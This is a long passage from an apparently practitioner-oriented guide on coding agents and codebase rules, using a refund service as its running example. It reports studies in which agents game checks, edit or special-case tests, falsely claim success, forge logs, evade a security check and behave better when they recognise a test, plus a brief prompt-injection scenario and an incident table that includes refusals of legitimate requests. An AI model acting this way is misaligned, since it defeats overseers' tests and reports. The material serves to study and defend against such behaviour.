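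A record of edits and commands shows what the agent changed and when. If the agent edited a test after three failed repairs, it was probably taking a shortcut. If it edited the test at the start, alongside the policy document, the edit probably followed from how it understood the task. A reviewer can also catch a false report by comparing the agent's summary with its edits. The record can't show whether the agent knew that the team would object.

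In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to make part of the web framework Django stop using outdated option names, but they altered a test so that it required an outdated name to take precedence. Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". A second model that reviewed the record accepted this explanation. The researchers couldn't tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

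An agent's written reasoning only sometimes helps reveal that it is gaming a check. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model's reasoning from training, which included a plan to skip the real work and the conclusion "Let's hack". Rogero also cites Thaman's finding that 72% of gaming episodes contained an explicit rationale, but the rationale often presented the trick as legitimate problem-solving.

Another way to investigate is to rerun the task with different instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, did this with a chess task that was supposed to test a model's own "ability". GPT-6 Astra used a chess program in all 20 runs. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that asked the model to rely on its own thinking, it didn't use the program in any of five runs. A misunderstanding may therefore explain at least part of the original behaviour, although the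 definition also gave the model a new instruction.

A similar test can point towards intent. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared runs with and without one added line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a planted shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53%. The line gave no other information about the task, so the newer model seems able to recognise the shortcut as unwanted. But peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single environment.

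### How often it happens

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder where they could read and edit most of the tests. On the 145 problems with clear tests, Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1%. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro hard-coded none, but tampered with the test script once. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the description, Codex hard-coded answers in four cases, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two.

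Claude Code also gave what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the clear problems. Such a program might solve small inputs correctly and return zero for every large one. The researchers counted these solutions separately because they could be an honest best effort.

In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues changed tests to contradict the task description, so no honest solution could pass. They told agents to follow the description and not to modify the tests, and counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of repository tasks, but only 2.9% of the contest problems altered in the same way. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, including objects coded to count as equal to whatever the test compares them with.

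Those figures describe models from 2025. The rates for newer models vary enormously:

| Models | Setting | Rate of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Scenarios from the safety company Gray Swan, not only coding | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | The same | 62.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | A benchmark of planted shortcuts | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | about 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Coding tasks with no honest solution | 45% |
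| Claude Opus 4.6 | Machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut | 76.1% |

The first two figures come from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), and the next two from peralice. The website allthings.how reports the Opus 4.7 result from Anthropic's own tests, and the last figure is from *BAITBENCH* (2026).

These rates depend on how strongly a benchmark encourages gaming and on what its makers count as gaming. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), whose tasks most models could solve honestly, rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Low rates may also understate gaming by models that behave better when they recognise a test, as Fable 5.2 seems to.

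Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports how often the model cheated during training. In one large group of coding environments, it earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were much more common. On a shared set of environments, an automated judge flagged attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. In 0.18% of episodes, Mythos 5.1's final report clearly contradicted what it had done.

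Training may also cause some of the problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate of gaming. It found gaming in every frontier model it tested, most often in Grok 4 and least often in Claude models.

Agents face fewer deliberate temptations in ordinary use. Rogero describes a study by the research organisation Transluce of real coding sessions, which looked for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case.

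### How far instructions lower the rate

A better prompt can greatly reduce gaming. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on contest problems with contradictory tests. All four prohibited changes to the tests. The loosest also told the agent to pass every test, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%.

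The table shows results from several studies. The Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 figures come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) covers cybersecurity exercises instead of programming.

| Model and tasks | Looser or no instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, contest problems with contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5, repository tasks with contradictory tests | 66% | 54% |
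| Claude Opus 4.1, the same repository tasks | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding problems | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, impossible coding problems | 45% | 12.5% |
| 22 models, cybersecurity exercises | 33% | 8.5% |

On the repository tasks, giving GPT-5 an approved way to give up reduced its cheating more than strictly worded instructions did. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

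General appeals to honesty have worked less well. In a 2025 experiment by the evaluation organisation METR, which Rogero reproduces, "Please do not cheat" left the cheating rate at 80%, and the rate was 95% when the prompt asked for only methods the designer likely intended. A prompt about valid methods lowered the rate in *BAITBENCH* by only six points. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest prompt increased cheating in four of the 22 models.

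These studies used different models and tasks, so they can't establish which wording is best. Still, the largest reductions on coding tasks came from telling the agent what to do when a test and the task conflict. The refund team could add this to AGENTS.md:

```
If a test contradicts the task or the refund policy, stop and name the test.
Don't change the test or write special code to make it pass.
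```

This takes almost no effort and could prevent more gaming than some of the mechanical defences below. But agents still game checks too often for a team to rely on it alone.

### When suppression is the right answer

An agent that is never allowed to suppress a finding has to change correct code whenever the checker raises a false alarm. In *CodeCureAgent*, Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) built an agent that first decides whether a warning deserves a repair. They tested it on 1,000 warnings from the analyser SonarQube in 106 Java projects.

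One warning flagged a private field as unused and recommended removing it. But code generated by the Lombok library used the field, so removing it would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube recognises this case, so a suppression that was once necessary can become obsolete.

CodeCureAgent divides the work between two agents. The first reads the rule's documentation, searches the project, classifies the warning as genuine or false, and explains why. The second repairs the code if the warning is genuine and suppresses the warning if it is false. A separate program then builds the project, checks that the warning has gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the tests. If any step fails, the second agent tries again.

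The first agent classified 30.4% of the warnings as false alarms. Joos and colleagues checked 291 warnings by hand, each for a different rule, and agreed with 91.8% of the classifications. They judged 86.3% of the final changes correct. Handling a warning took four minutes and cost about three cents on average.

However, the three-step check offers little protection against a wrong suppression. A suppression comment removes the warning without breaking the build or the tests, whether or not the warning was genuine. The result therefore depends on the classification, which was wrong for about one in twelve of the warnings checked. A team can require the agent to write its reason next to each suppression, and have a person approve suppressions of important rules, such as the ban on unsafe queries.

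### Rule files the agent cannot write

The most direct defence against an agent editing the rules is to block those edits, which a hook can do. The protected files should include the linter's configuration, the structural tests, the continuous integration settings and the hooks themselves. *YUL* (2026) explains that when a hook blocks an edit, the model receives the hook's message in place of the result and can try something else. The message should tell the agent how to ask a person for a rule change.

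A hook that monitors only the editing tool can miss changes that a shell command makes to a file. Continuous integration should therefore use the approved copies of protected files instead of the agent's. Zhong and colleagues did something similar in their read-only setting by restoring the original tests before scoring. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, and agents could still solve ordinary tasks. However, it didn't stop agents from special-casing tests.

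Protecting tests from edits can also block legitimate work. An agent that adds a promotion has to update the refund tests, so the team can't lock every test permanently. It could lock the structural tests and require a person's approval for changes to the company policy tests. Locking files doesn't prevent suppression comments and casts, because they sit in source files that the agent must be able to edit.

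A faulty check can lead agents to work around it, as unreadable barcodes led nurses to do. In one case Anthropic describes, a malfunctioning security check blocked all of Fable 5.1's version-control commands. The model rewrote a routine command so that the check wouldn't recognise it, and a second control blocked the attempt. Anthropic's monitoring found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it examined.

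### A suppression count that may only fall

A team can control suppressions in ordinary files by counting them. If the refund service contains 40 suppression comments, continuous integration stores that number and rejects any change that raises it. When somebody removes one, the limit drops to 39. The old suppressions can stay until the team has time to remove them. The same method works for casts and excluded folders.

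An agent can easily satisfy a check on the total number of suppressions without improving the code. It could remove an obsolete suppression of a style rule and add one for an unsafe query, and the total would still be 40. Counting suppressions separately for each rule would catch this. Counting suppressions also doesn't catch an agent that rewrites bad code until the rule no longer matches it, as the models in Lunghi's study sometimes did.

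The limit will sometimes block a justified suppression too. This will happen often if a linter raises as many false alarms as SonarQube did in Joos's experiment, and an agent trying to stay within the limit may break correct code instead of suppressing the warning. A person therefore needs to be able to raise the limit and record the reason.

### A check that the feature survives

An agent can clear a finding by deleting the feature, as agents did in Wynter's study, and neither protected rules nor a suppression count will detect it. To catch this, a team needs a test of what the feature does. In the refund service, such a test could make a payment fail and then check that the message and order number appear in the logging system. Deleting the print statement would clear the lint finding but make this test fail.

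Somebody has to write that test before the agent starts clearing findings, and the test protects only the behaviour it covers. If it checks for the message but not the order number, an agent can drop the number and the test will still pass.

### Hidden tests

An agent can't special-case a test it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the cheating rate fell almost to zero. But the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, because they had lost useful feedback. A team can keep most tests visible and reserve some for continuous integration.

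In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. No hard-coded solution to a clear problem passed all the hidden tests, but three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions did, because the hidden tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. A few legitimate solutions failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case, so failing one doesn't prove that the agent gamed the tests.

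Zhao's method of combining features makes hidden tests more useful. The visible tests for the refund service might check a promotion and a partial refund separately, while a hidden test checks a partial refund during a promotion. The written requirements must already cover that combination, or the agent could fail for not guessing an unstated requirement. The team also has fewer hidden tests over time, because a failing test is no longer hidden from an agent once somebody pastes it into the prompt for the agent to fix.

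### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves by planting small faults in the program, one at a time, and running the tests after each. If every test still passes, the tests don't constrain that part of the program.

Suppose the refund service decides with this function whether a purchase is recent enough:

```go
func withinPeriod(days int) bool {
	return days <= 30
}
```

There are two tests. A refund after 10 days must be allowed, and one after 90 days must be refused. Both pass, and together they run every line of the function. A mutation tool might plant these four faults:

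| Planted fault | Test for day 10 | Test for day 90 | Noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `days < 30` | passes | passes | No |
| `days <= 31` | passes | passes | No |
| `days > 30` | fails | fails | Yes |
| always `true` | passes | fails | Yes |

The tests detect two of the four faults. They would also pass with a limit of 60 days. If the team adds a test that checks that a refund is allowed on day 30 and another that checks that one is refused on day 31, the tests detect all four faults, and the 60-day limit fails too.

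Mutation testing makes weakened tests visible. If an agent later deletes the test for day 30, the remaining tests still pass and run every line, but the first fault goes unnoticed again. Mutation testing can also reveal special-casing. When code contains a separate answer for the order used in the test, the test never reaches the general calculation, so faults planted there go unnoticed.

The method is slow because the tool may have to run the tests once for every fault. With 400 faults and tests that take 30 seconds, a full run takes more than three hours. A team can save time by planting faults only in changed lines.

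Some planted faults also don't change what the program does. If a function returns the larger of two amounts, changing `a > b` to `a >= b` has no effect, since either amount is correct when they are equal. No test of the function's behavior can detect that change. A team that demands a perfect score would give the agent another proxy to game, so someone has to be able to dismiss such faults.

Mutation testing also doesn't show whether the tests check for the right behaviour. If an agent sets the limit to 60 days and writes tests for days 60 and 61, those tests will catch the equivalent four faults. Only a comparison with the company's policy would show that the limit should be 30 days.

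## Which errors can no rule in the codebase catch?

Under the refund service's fourth rule, the company pays only those refunds that its policy allows. Suppose an agent writes this function to make the decision:

```go
func mayRefund(o Order, today time.Time) bool {
	return today.Sub(o.PurchasedAt) <= 60*24*time.Hour
}
```

The function compiles, sits in the right layer, prints nothing and runs no query, so it breaks none of the other three rules. But it allows refunds for 60 days after purchase, although the policy allows only 30. No tool can report this error, because the policy isn't in the code.

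### How much of the policy a program can check

The team can write the policy as data, in a table that every refund decision has to read:

```
product     bought from   bought until   refund period
standard    any           any            30 days
standard    2026-11-20    2026-11-30     60 days
clearance   any           any            14 days
```

A test can now check, for each row, that the service allows a refund on the last day of the period and refuses one the next day. Another test can fail if a product has no row, or if two promotions for the same product overlap. A lint rule can reject code elsewhere in the service that compares a purchase date with a fixed number of days, as `mayRefund` does.

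None of these checks can show that the table is right. If somebody types 60 instead of 30 in the first row, tests that take their limits from the table still pass. The table also doesn't specify whether the period starts when the customer pays or when the parcel arrives. And it has no row for cases where a manager wants to approve an angry customer's refund anyway.

Still, a written policy makes many more errors detectable. *Anota* (2025) describes a system in which developers annotate their code with the behaviour they intend. Another program runs the code on many generated inputs, and the system reports any run that violates an annotation. The system rediscovered 43 known vulnerabilities in popular open-source projects and found 22 new ones, but it cannot check a rule that nobody thought to write down.

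### The theoretical limit

Even with a complete written policy, no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever pay a late refund. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that the same limit applies to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. His theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a print statement.

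To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever pays a refund after day 30. For any program P that pays no refunds, we could write a new program that runs P and then pays a refund on day 31. The new program pays a late refund only if P eventually finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether P finishes, but Alan Turing had already proved that no program can do this in every case.

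A practical checker has to miss some errors, raise some false alarms or restrict the language. Most linters miss errors. For example, a rule against Go's print functions doesn't detect a message that reaches the console by another route. A checker that reports everything it can't prove safe will raise false alarms instead. The `safedb` package restricts the language by rejecting every query the program assembles from ordinary strings while running, including harmless ones.

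Despite Rice's theorem, it is still possible to prove a particular program correct, or to test a small function on every input that matters. The team could test the refund decision for every day from 0 to 1,000 in a fraction of a second. For most teams, missing information is probably a bigger obstacle than the theorem, because even a proof requires somebody to state what the program should do.

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler judges that ordinary tools reliably catch structural problems such as copied code and missing test coverage. But she finds that neither tools nor reviews by a language model reliably catch misdiagnosed bugs, unnecessary features or misunderstood instructions. This is a practitioner's assessment, but several experiments show how such errors get past a checker.

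### Requirements that the agent never received

An agent asked to "add refunds for cancelled orders" needs to know which cancellations qualify. If it guesses, it can write clean code that implements the wrong policy.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such gaps matter. They built 100 tasks from paid jobs on the freelance platform Upwork and gave agents an incomplete request for each. In the standard setup, the agent could question a second model before programming. This second model played the client and had the full requirements. An agent passed a task only if its finished program passed every acceptance test.

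GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. The 6% and 5% pass rates exaggerate the effect of missing business rules, because some of the missing details were about how the tests would start the program and what output they required. But the agents also failed at least a quarter of the tasks when they had complete requirements, so asking questions solves only part of the problem.

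An agent can also misunderstand the client's answer. Li and colleagues questioned each model separately about the requirements. Of those that the initial request had left out and the client had then fully explained, the models got between 2.8% and 6.4% wrong, depending on the model. A linter can't detect such a misunderstanding, but the client might if the agent has to restate the requirements before it starts.

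### Missing permission checks

Suppose an agent adds a page that shows the status of a refund. Only customers who have logged in can open the page, and it calls this function:

```go
func FindRefund(db *safedb.DB, id int) (*sql.Rows, error) {
	return db.Find("SELECT amount, status FROM refunds WHERE id = ?", id)
}
```

The query follows the rule on parameters, but any customer can change the number in the page's address and read somebody else's refund. The query should also require that the refund belong to the logged-in customer. A structural test for a permission check at every web address would pass, because the login check is there.

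In an example adapted from *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), a web page returns an invoice to any user who supplies its number. The same code would be correct in an application whose users share all their invoices. One rule can cover pasting a customer's name into a query, because that is dangerous in every application. But who may see which data depends on the application.

Such flaws can do a lot of damage. In November 2025, a permission flaw in OpenReview, a platform for reviewing scientific papers, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 conference submissions. Some people who obtained the data harassed reviewers or tried to bribe them.

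Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published flaws of this kind. The analysers CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them, and an agent without a set procedure found three. Their system found 19 by having agents go through an application one web address at a time, infer what each address should guarantee, and try to construct a request that breaks the guarantee. A model that checked the system's reports confirmed only 51% of them, so they are more useful as a list for a person to review than as a reason to block a merge.

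The refund team can state who owns a refund, so it doesn't have to guess. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), which describes another detector, notes that some approaches build access rules into the programming language, but that applications have to be written specifically for them. A small service could adopt a simple version in which the only function that reads refunds requires a customer's identity and adds the ownership condition itself. Support staff would still need another function, and somebody would have to decide which of them may use it.

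### Repairs based on a wrong diagnosis

An agent can understand its task and still misunderstand the code. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the task was to make a program reject invalid settings for the data store Redis. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a function to check the settings and assumed the program would call it when loading them. Every name in the patch existed and the types matched, but the function never ran, because the program called such functions only for the top-level sections of the settings.

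Wang and colleagues examined 400 attempts at repository tasks by four open models. They traced 127 of the 188 incorrect patches to at least one false claim in the model's written reasoning. Type checkers offer little help because, in a sample of the false claims, only 11.3% referred to something that didn't exist or to the wrong object, while 53.3% misstated what a real piece of code does or must do.

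To test the link between claims and errors, the researchers returned to the point just before each patch was final and told the agent which claim was false. The agent then fixed the related defect in 89% of cases, but correcting all the traced claims completed only 11.7% of the failed tasks, often because the patches had other defects. False claims also occurred in 96.7% of the successful attempts, so counting them would be a poor way to detect bad patches.

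Sometimes the diagnosis points to the wrong file. *SHERLOC* (2026), which describes a tool that locates bugs for repair agents, includes a case in which the tool traced a bug to Django's `lookups.py`. The actual fix was in `query.py` and addressed a different cause.

A test that reproduces the reported problem is a better defence than another lint rule. In the Redis case, such a test would load a file with invalid settings in the normal way and expect an error. A test that called the new function directly would pass even though the program never calls that function.

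### Unneeded code and duplicated logic

Suppose the team asks for a field where customers can explain why they want a refund. The agent adds the field and also makes the service retry failed payments automatically. Nobody asked for the retries, but they break no rule.

A reviewer can even cause this problem. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which agents criticise each other's plans. One task was to add an option to the astronomy library Astropy, and an agent working alone solved it in 24 lines. In the review system, one agent asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately. The main agent then wrote that function and removed an existing setting, and its 32-line patch failed the hidden tests.

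*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) measured unneeded code by undoing each block of a successful patch separately and checking whether the tests still passed. In patches by 18 models for SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks examined further, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on certain inputs.

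Human developers left slightly more unneeded code than the agents, so the problem isn't unique to language models. The ranking reversed when the researchers also counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developers' fix. By that measure, the agents did worse by 4.5 percentage points.

A team can't easily automate the clean-up. Goel and colleagues tried removing every block that neither the agent's own tests nor the repository's existing tests required. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the removed blocks were needed, and 11% of the shortened patches no longer solved the task.

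Agents also reimplement code that the project already has. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents complete sequences of five related tasks in the same repository. The share of sequences with reimplemented logic rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth, while test results barely changed. The agents read nearly all of the relevant functions they had written earlier but called only 67% to 86% of them, depending on the model and agent program.

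Tools find copied text easily, but *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) notes that language models tend to write the same logic in different words, which existing detectors often miss. Rice's theorem also rules out a checker that can always determine whether two functions behave identically. In the refund service, one page might count the days since a purchase while another compares two dates. If an agent updates only one for a promotion, the pages will give customers different answers. The policy table prevents this duplication only because somebody anticipated it.

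### Faults that appear only when the program runs

The automatic retries could cause a fault that neither program has by itself. Suppose the payment provider pays a refund, but its confirmation never reaches the service. The service treats the payment as failed and requests it again, so the customer receives the money twice. A linter that reads the service's code has no information about how the provider handles a repeated request.

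A tool also can't reliably judge a program's speed from its code. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse, and three helped less than promised. Fourteen changed what the program did on inputs that its tests didn't cover. In a sample of 1,262 such changes, only 11% included a performance test or benchmark.

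Code can also work on a developer's computer and fail where the company runs it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that added a storage package to a program on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code on Cloudflare's servers. The package needed a component that Cloudflare Workers lacked, and the live system crashed. A test in a copy of the real environment could have caught this. After the crash, the team could ban the package with a lint rule, but the rule would cover only that package.

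### What users report about coding agents

The Cloudflare crash is one of 547 incidents in the study by Al Hasan and Biswas. They collected 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and people read those and confirmed 547 as real safety failures in ordinary use. The researchers also selected 185 relevant papers from 68,816. They derived 33 types of failure from the incidents and papers, in seven groups such as system safety and maintainability.

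Some of the worst damage happened outside the repository. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose a $375-a-month database meant for large companies and duplicated several other services. The developer noticed after six months, when the bill had reached $2,400 instead of about $30.

The table lists the most common types of failure. One incident can count under several types. Al Hasan and Biswas didn't ask whether a rule in the codebase would have helped, so the last column is an estimate from their definitions and examples.

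| What the agent did | Incidents | Could a codebase rule have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 221 | Sometimes: a hook can protect a named file, but a one-off request seldom has a rule behind it |
| Deleted data or working code | 134 | Rarely: tests can reveal a missing feature, but only backups restore lost data |
| Got around an access limit | 100 | No: the system outside the agent has to enforce the limit |
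| Lost track of earlier decisions or the project's state | 89 | Sometimes, if a test or lint rule covers the decision |
| Claimed to have done work without evidence | 86 | No, though continuous integration can contradict a claim about tests |
| Forged evidence, such as a log | 53 | No: reviewers need records that the agent can't edit |
| Presented flawed or unverified code as ready | 50 | Partly: checks find some of the flaws |
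| Exposed passwords or other sensitive data | 44 | Partly: a scanner can block a key in a commit, but not one in a network request |
| Wrote insecure code | 41 | Often: `safedb`, for example, prevents SQL injection |
| Gave an explanation that contradicted its code | 34 | No: somebody has to compare the two |
| Damaged the program's design | 25 | Partly: structural tests catch forbidden imports, but not needless complexity |
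| Broke the computer's setup or the deployment process | 24 | Rarely: an isolated environment limits the damage |
| Exhausted memory or processing power | 14 | Rarely: this needs a limit while the program runs |
| Hid an error instead of fixing it | 13 | Partly, if the team protects its tests and counts suppressions |
| Refused a legitimate request | 12 | No |
| Called functions that don't exist | 10 | Usually: a type checker reports most of them |
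| Corrupted data | 10 | Sometimes: a check can reject a malformed file |
| Wrote offensive or biased code | 10 | Rarely: a word list catches only crude cases |

Codebase rules would clearly have helped with only a small part of these failures. That doesn't mean the rules are useless, because people rarely report mistakes that the compiler has already stopped. The study also can't show how often agents fail, since it contains only failures and people are more likely to report serious ones. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical severity. Many of the reports date from 2025, so newer models may fail in different ways.

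### Deliberate faults

Someone who wants to steal from the company could change the refund policy function to approve every request from one account. An attacker might get an agent to make this change by hiding instructions in a file the agent reads. The change would pass the type checker and the linter, and it would pass the tests as long as none of them used that account.

Constraints might still help a reviewer notice the faults that no rule can catch. In a preliminary experiment in *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026), a small reviewer model caught more planted faults in a program with strict types and checks than in a looser version. The program had only about 500 lines and 11 faults, and an earlier way of prompting the reviewer gave the opposite result.

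### Other protections for the refund service

Someone who knows the refund policy should review every change to the policy table and the function that reads it. Both are small enough to compare line by line with the company's written policy. The reviewer should also check whether the task required each new behaviour, which would expose the automatic retries.

Behavioural tests can protect the policy after that review, but it matters who decides the expected results. In the study by Goel and colleagues, tests added by agents caught 68% of artificial bugs, while the benchmark's own tests caught 77%. Böckeler says that relying on tests written by AI is "not good enough yet", and reports that some colleagues have had good results with approved fixtures, where a person approves example inputs and expected outputs, and the tests check the program's outputs against them. A member of the refund staff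 could approve 20 example orders without reading any code.

Checks in the running service can limit the damage from errors that get through. The service can cap each refund at the purchase price and alert someone if the day's refunds far exceed the usual total. It can also prevent double payments by attaching a unique key to each refund, if the provider supports such keys.

Permissions have to cover what the agent does outside the code. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend matching permissions to the task, saving a restore point before risky work, and requiring human approval for sensitive operations. They also want tools to back up an agent's claims with command records and lists of changed files. The team can add a spending alert for cloud services. An alert at $50 would have exposed the $375 database within the first month.

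## What does a rule cost, and how can a team tell whether it works?

Even when a rule catches real errors, somebody has to write the check, sort out its false alarms and update it when the project changes. A team can estimate whether a rule such as the refund service's ban on console output is worth this work, and can test the estimate.

### From a repeated error to a check

One print statement in an agent's change is a weak reason for a rule, because the agent may never write another. If the agent writes three in a month, the team can add a line to AGENTS.md, which takes a minute. If print statements keep appearing after that, the team can write a lint rule. Some errors don't need a lint rule, because a recurring clean-up like OpenAI's removes them with little effort.

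Before the rule blocks anything, the team can run it in continuous integration for a month, recording the findings without showing them to the agent. The team then knows how often agents break the rule, how many findings are false alarms, and how much existing code would fail.

As of January 2018, Google fixed its existing code before enforcing a new rule, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. Engineers who wanted to add a check to the Java compiler first ran it on the whole codebase. They generated a fix for each violation and sent it to the team that owned the code. Once the owners had approved all the fixes, the engineers made the check a compile error. Of the developers surveyed about such fixes, 57% were happy to have received one and 2% responded negatively.

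### How well models write checks

Many rules can be stated in a sentence, but enforcing them takes a small program written for a particular linter. Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, tested whether models can write that program from the sentence. Their benchmark, LINTBENCH, contains 113 rules from Android Lint, the standard linter for Android apps. One rule, for example, warns against giving a random-number generator a fixed starting value, which makes its output predictable. They used the original developers' tests to determine whether a model's program worked.

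The table shows the share of rules for which each model produced a working check within five calls. In the repair columns, the model received compiler errors and failed-test messages after each attempt. In the last two columns, it also received relevant passages from the linter's documentation.

| Model | Best result from prompting alone | With repair | With repair and documentation | Model cost per working check |
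|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.6% | 80.5% | 85.0% | $0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.8% | 66.4% | 75.2% | $0.12 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 48.7% | 49.6% | 69.0% | $0.17 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 37.2% | 50.4% | 56.6% | $0.26 |

With prompting alone, most failed first attempts didn't compile, often because the model had called linter functions that don't exist. Error messages and documentation nearly eliminated this problem. Of the checks that compiled but never passed their tests, 87% missed violations, and about half reported nothing. When a check reports nothing, a team can easily assume the code is clean, so the team should always try a new check on a file that breaks the rule.

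A team would probably get worse results with its own rules. The models received messages from the same tests that were later used to score them, and those tests covered only some of the correct code that a check might wrongly flag. Fakorede and colleagues had also removed 35 rules, mostly because the description left out something the tests required or because the tests depended on other rules. Even with repair and documentation, the models passed the tests for only 12.1% of those rules. A team's first description of a rule may well be just as incomplete.

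*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task and checks more thoroughly for false alarms. Each of its 300 tasks starts from a known vulnerability in an open-source project and the patch that fixed it. An agent has 50 minutes to write a checker for that type of flaw. The checker must distinguish the vulnerable version from the fixed one, and at most 25% of a sample of its other findings in the project may be false alarms. A judge model also scores the checker's logic and the agent's working process.

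Across 21 combinations of model and agent program, an average of 32.3% of attempts passed. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 with the agent program OpenCode, reached 45.3%. Most checkers compiled (78.3%) and distinguished the two versions (73.7%). Of the 4,360 failed attempts that He and colleagues analysed, 25.3% ran out of time, 23.0% followed an inadequate process, 21.2% misrepresented the flaw and 16.0% raised too many false alarms. Only 1.1% failed to compile or register. In some cases, the agent planned to follow the program's possible paths but wrote a simple pattern match that ignored them.

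The pass rate understates how many checkers were usable, because it includes requirements on the agent's working process and normal completion, and a team would care more about the checker itself. Without those requirements, the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with OpenCode rises from 39.7% to 48.7%. Guidance also seems to matter a great deal. The same combination passed only 8.3% of tasks without the benchmark's library of instructions and example checkers, although other differences between the runs may explain part of the drop. A team that asks an agent for a lint rule should therefore give it a working rule to imitate.

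Neither study included newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better. The ban on console output is also easier to check than most of these flaws, because the linter only has to find calls to a few functions.

### Settings instead of new checks

Sometimes the linter already has the right check and only needs to be configured. In *Still Manual?*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o translate Google's coding standards into settings for two linters, Checkstyle for Java and ESLint for JavaScript. Their system, LintCFG, rewrites each standard in a small formal language, matches it with the linter's documented options and checks that the two agree.

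LintCFG produced entirely correct settings for 72.1% of the 68 Java standards and 71.1% of the 149 JavaScript standards. GPT-4o, given the Java standards and the full Checkstyle documentation in an ordinary prompt, got 38.2% right. Only 19% of the individual settings it produced were correct, so a team that accepted them would have enforced many rules it never chose. GPT-4o is an old model, and current models would probably make fewer of these errors.

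For 27.9% of the Java standards and 59.7% of the JavaScript ones, the correct answer was that no setting exists. For example, Checkstyle can't enforce a Java standard about imports of a certain kind of class, because doing so requires information from other files.

A setting's name can also mislead people. In a small user study, one participant had to enforce a standard for where braces go in empty blocks but chose Checkstyle's `EmptyBlock` setting, which restricts empty blocks themselves. Even if an agent proposes the settings, somebody should try each one on an example that breaks the standard and another that follows it.

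### The break-even sum

With the figures from the silent month, the team can estimate whether the rule is worth having:

```
monthly gain = changes × share that break the rule × share caught × saving per catch
               − false alarms × cost of each
               − upkeep
```

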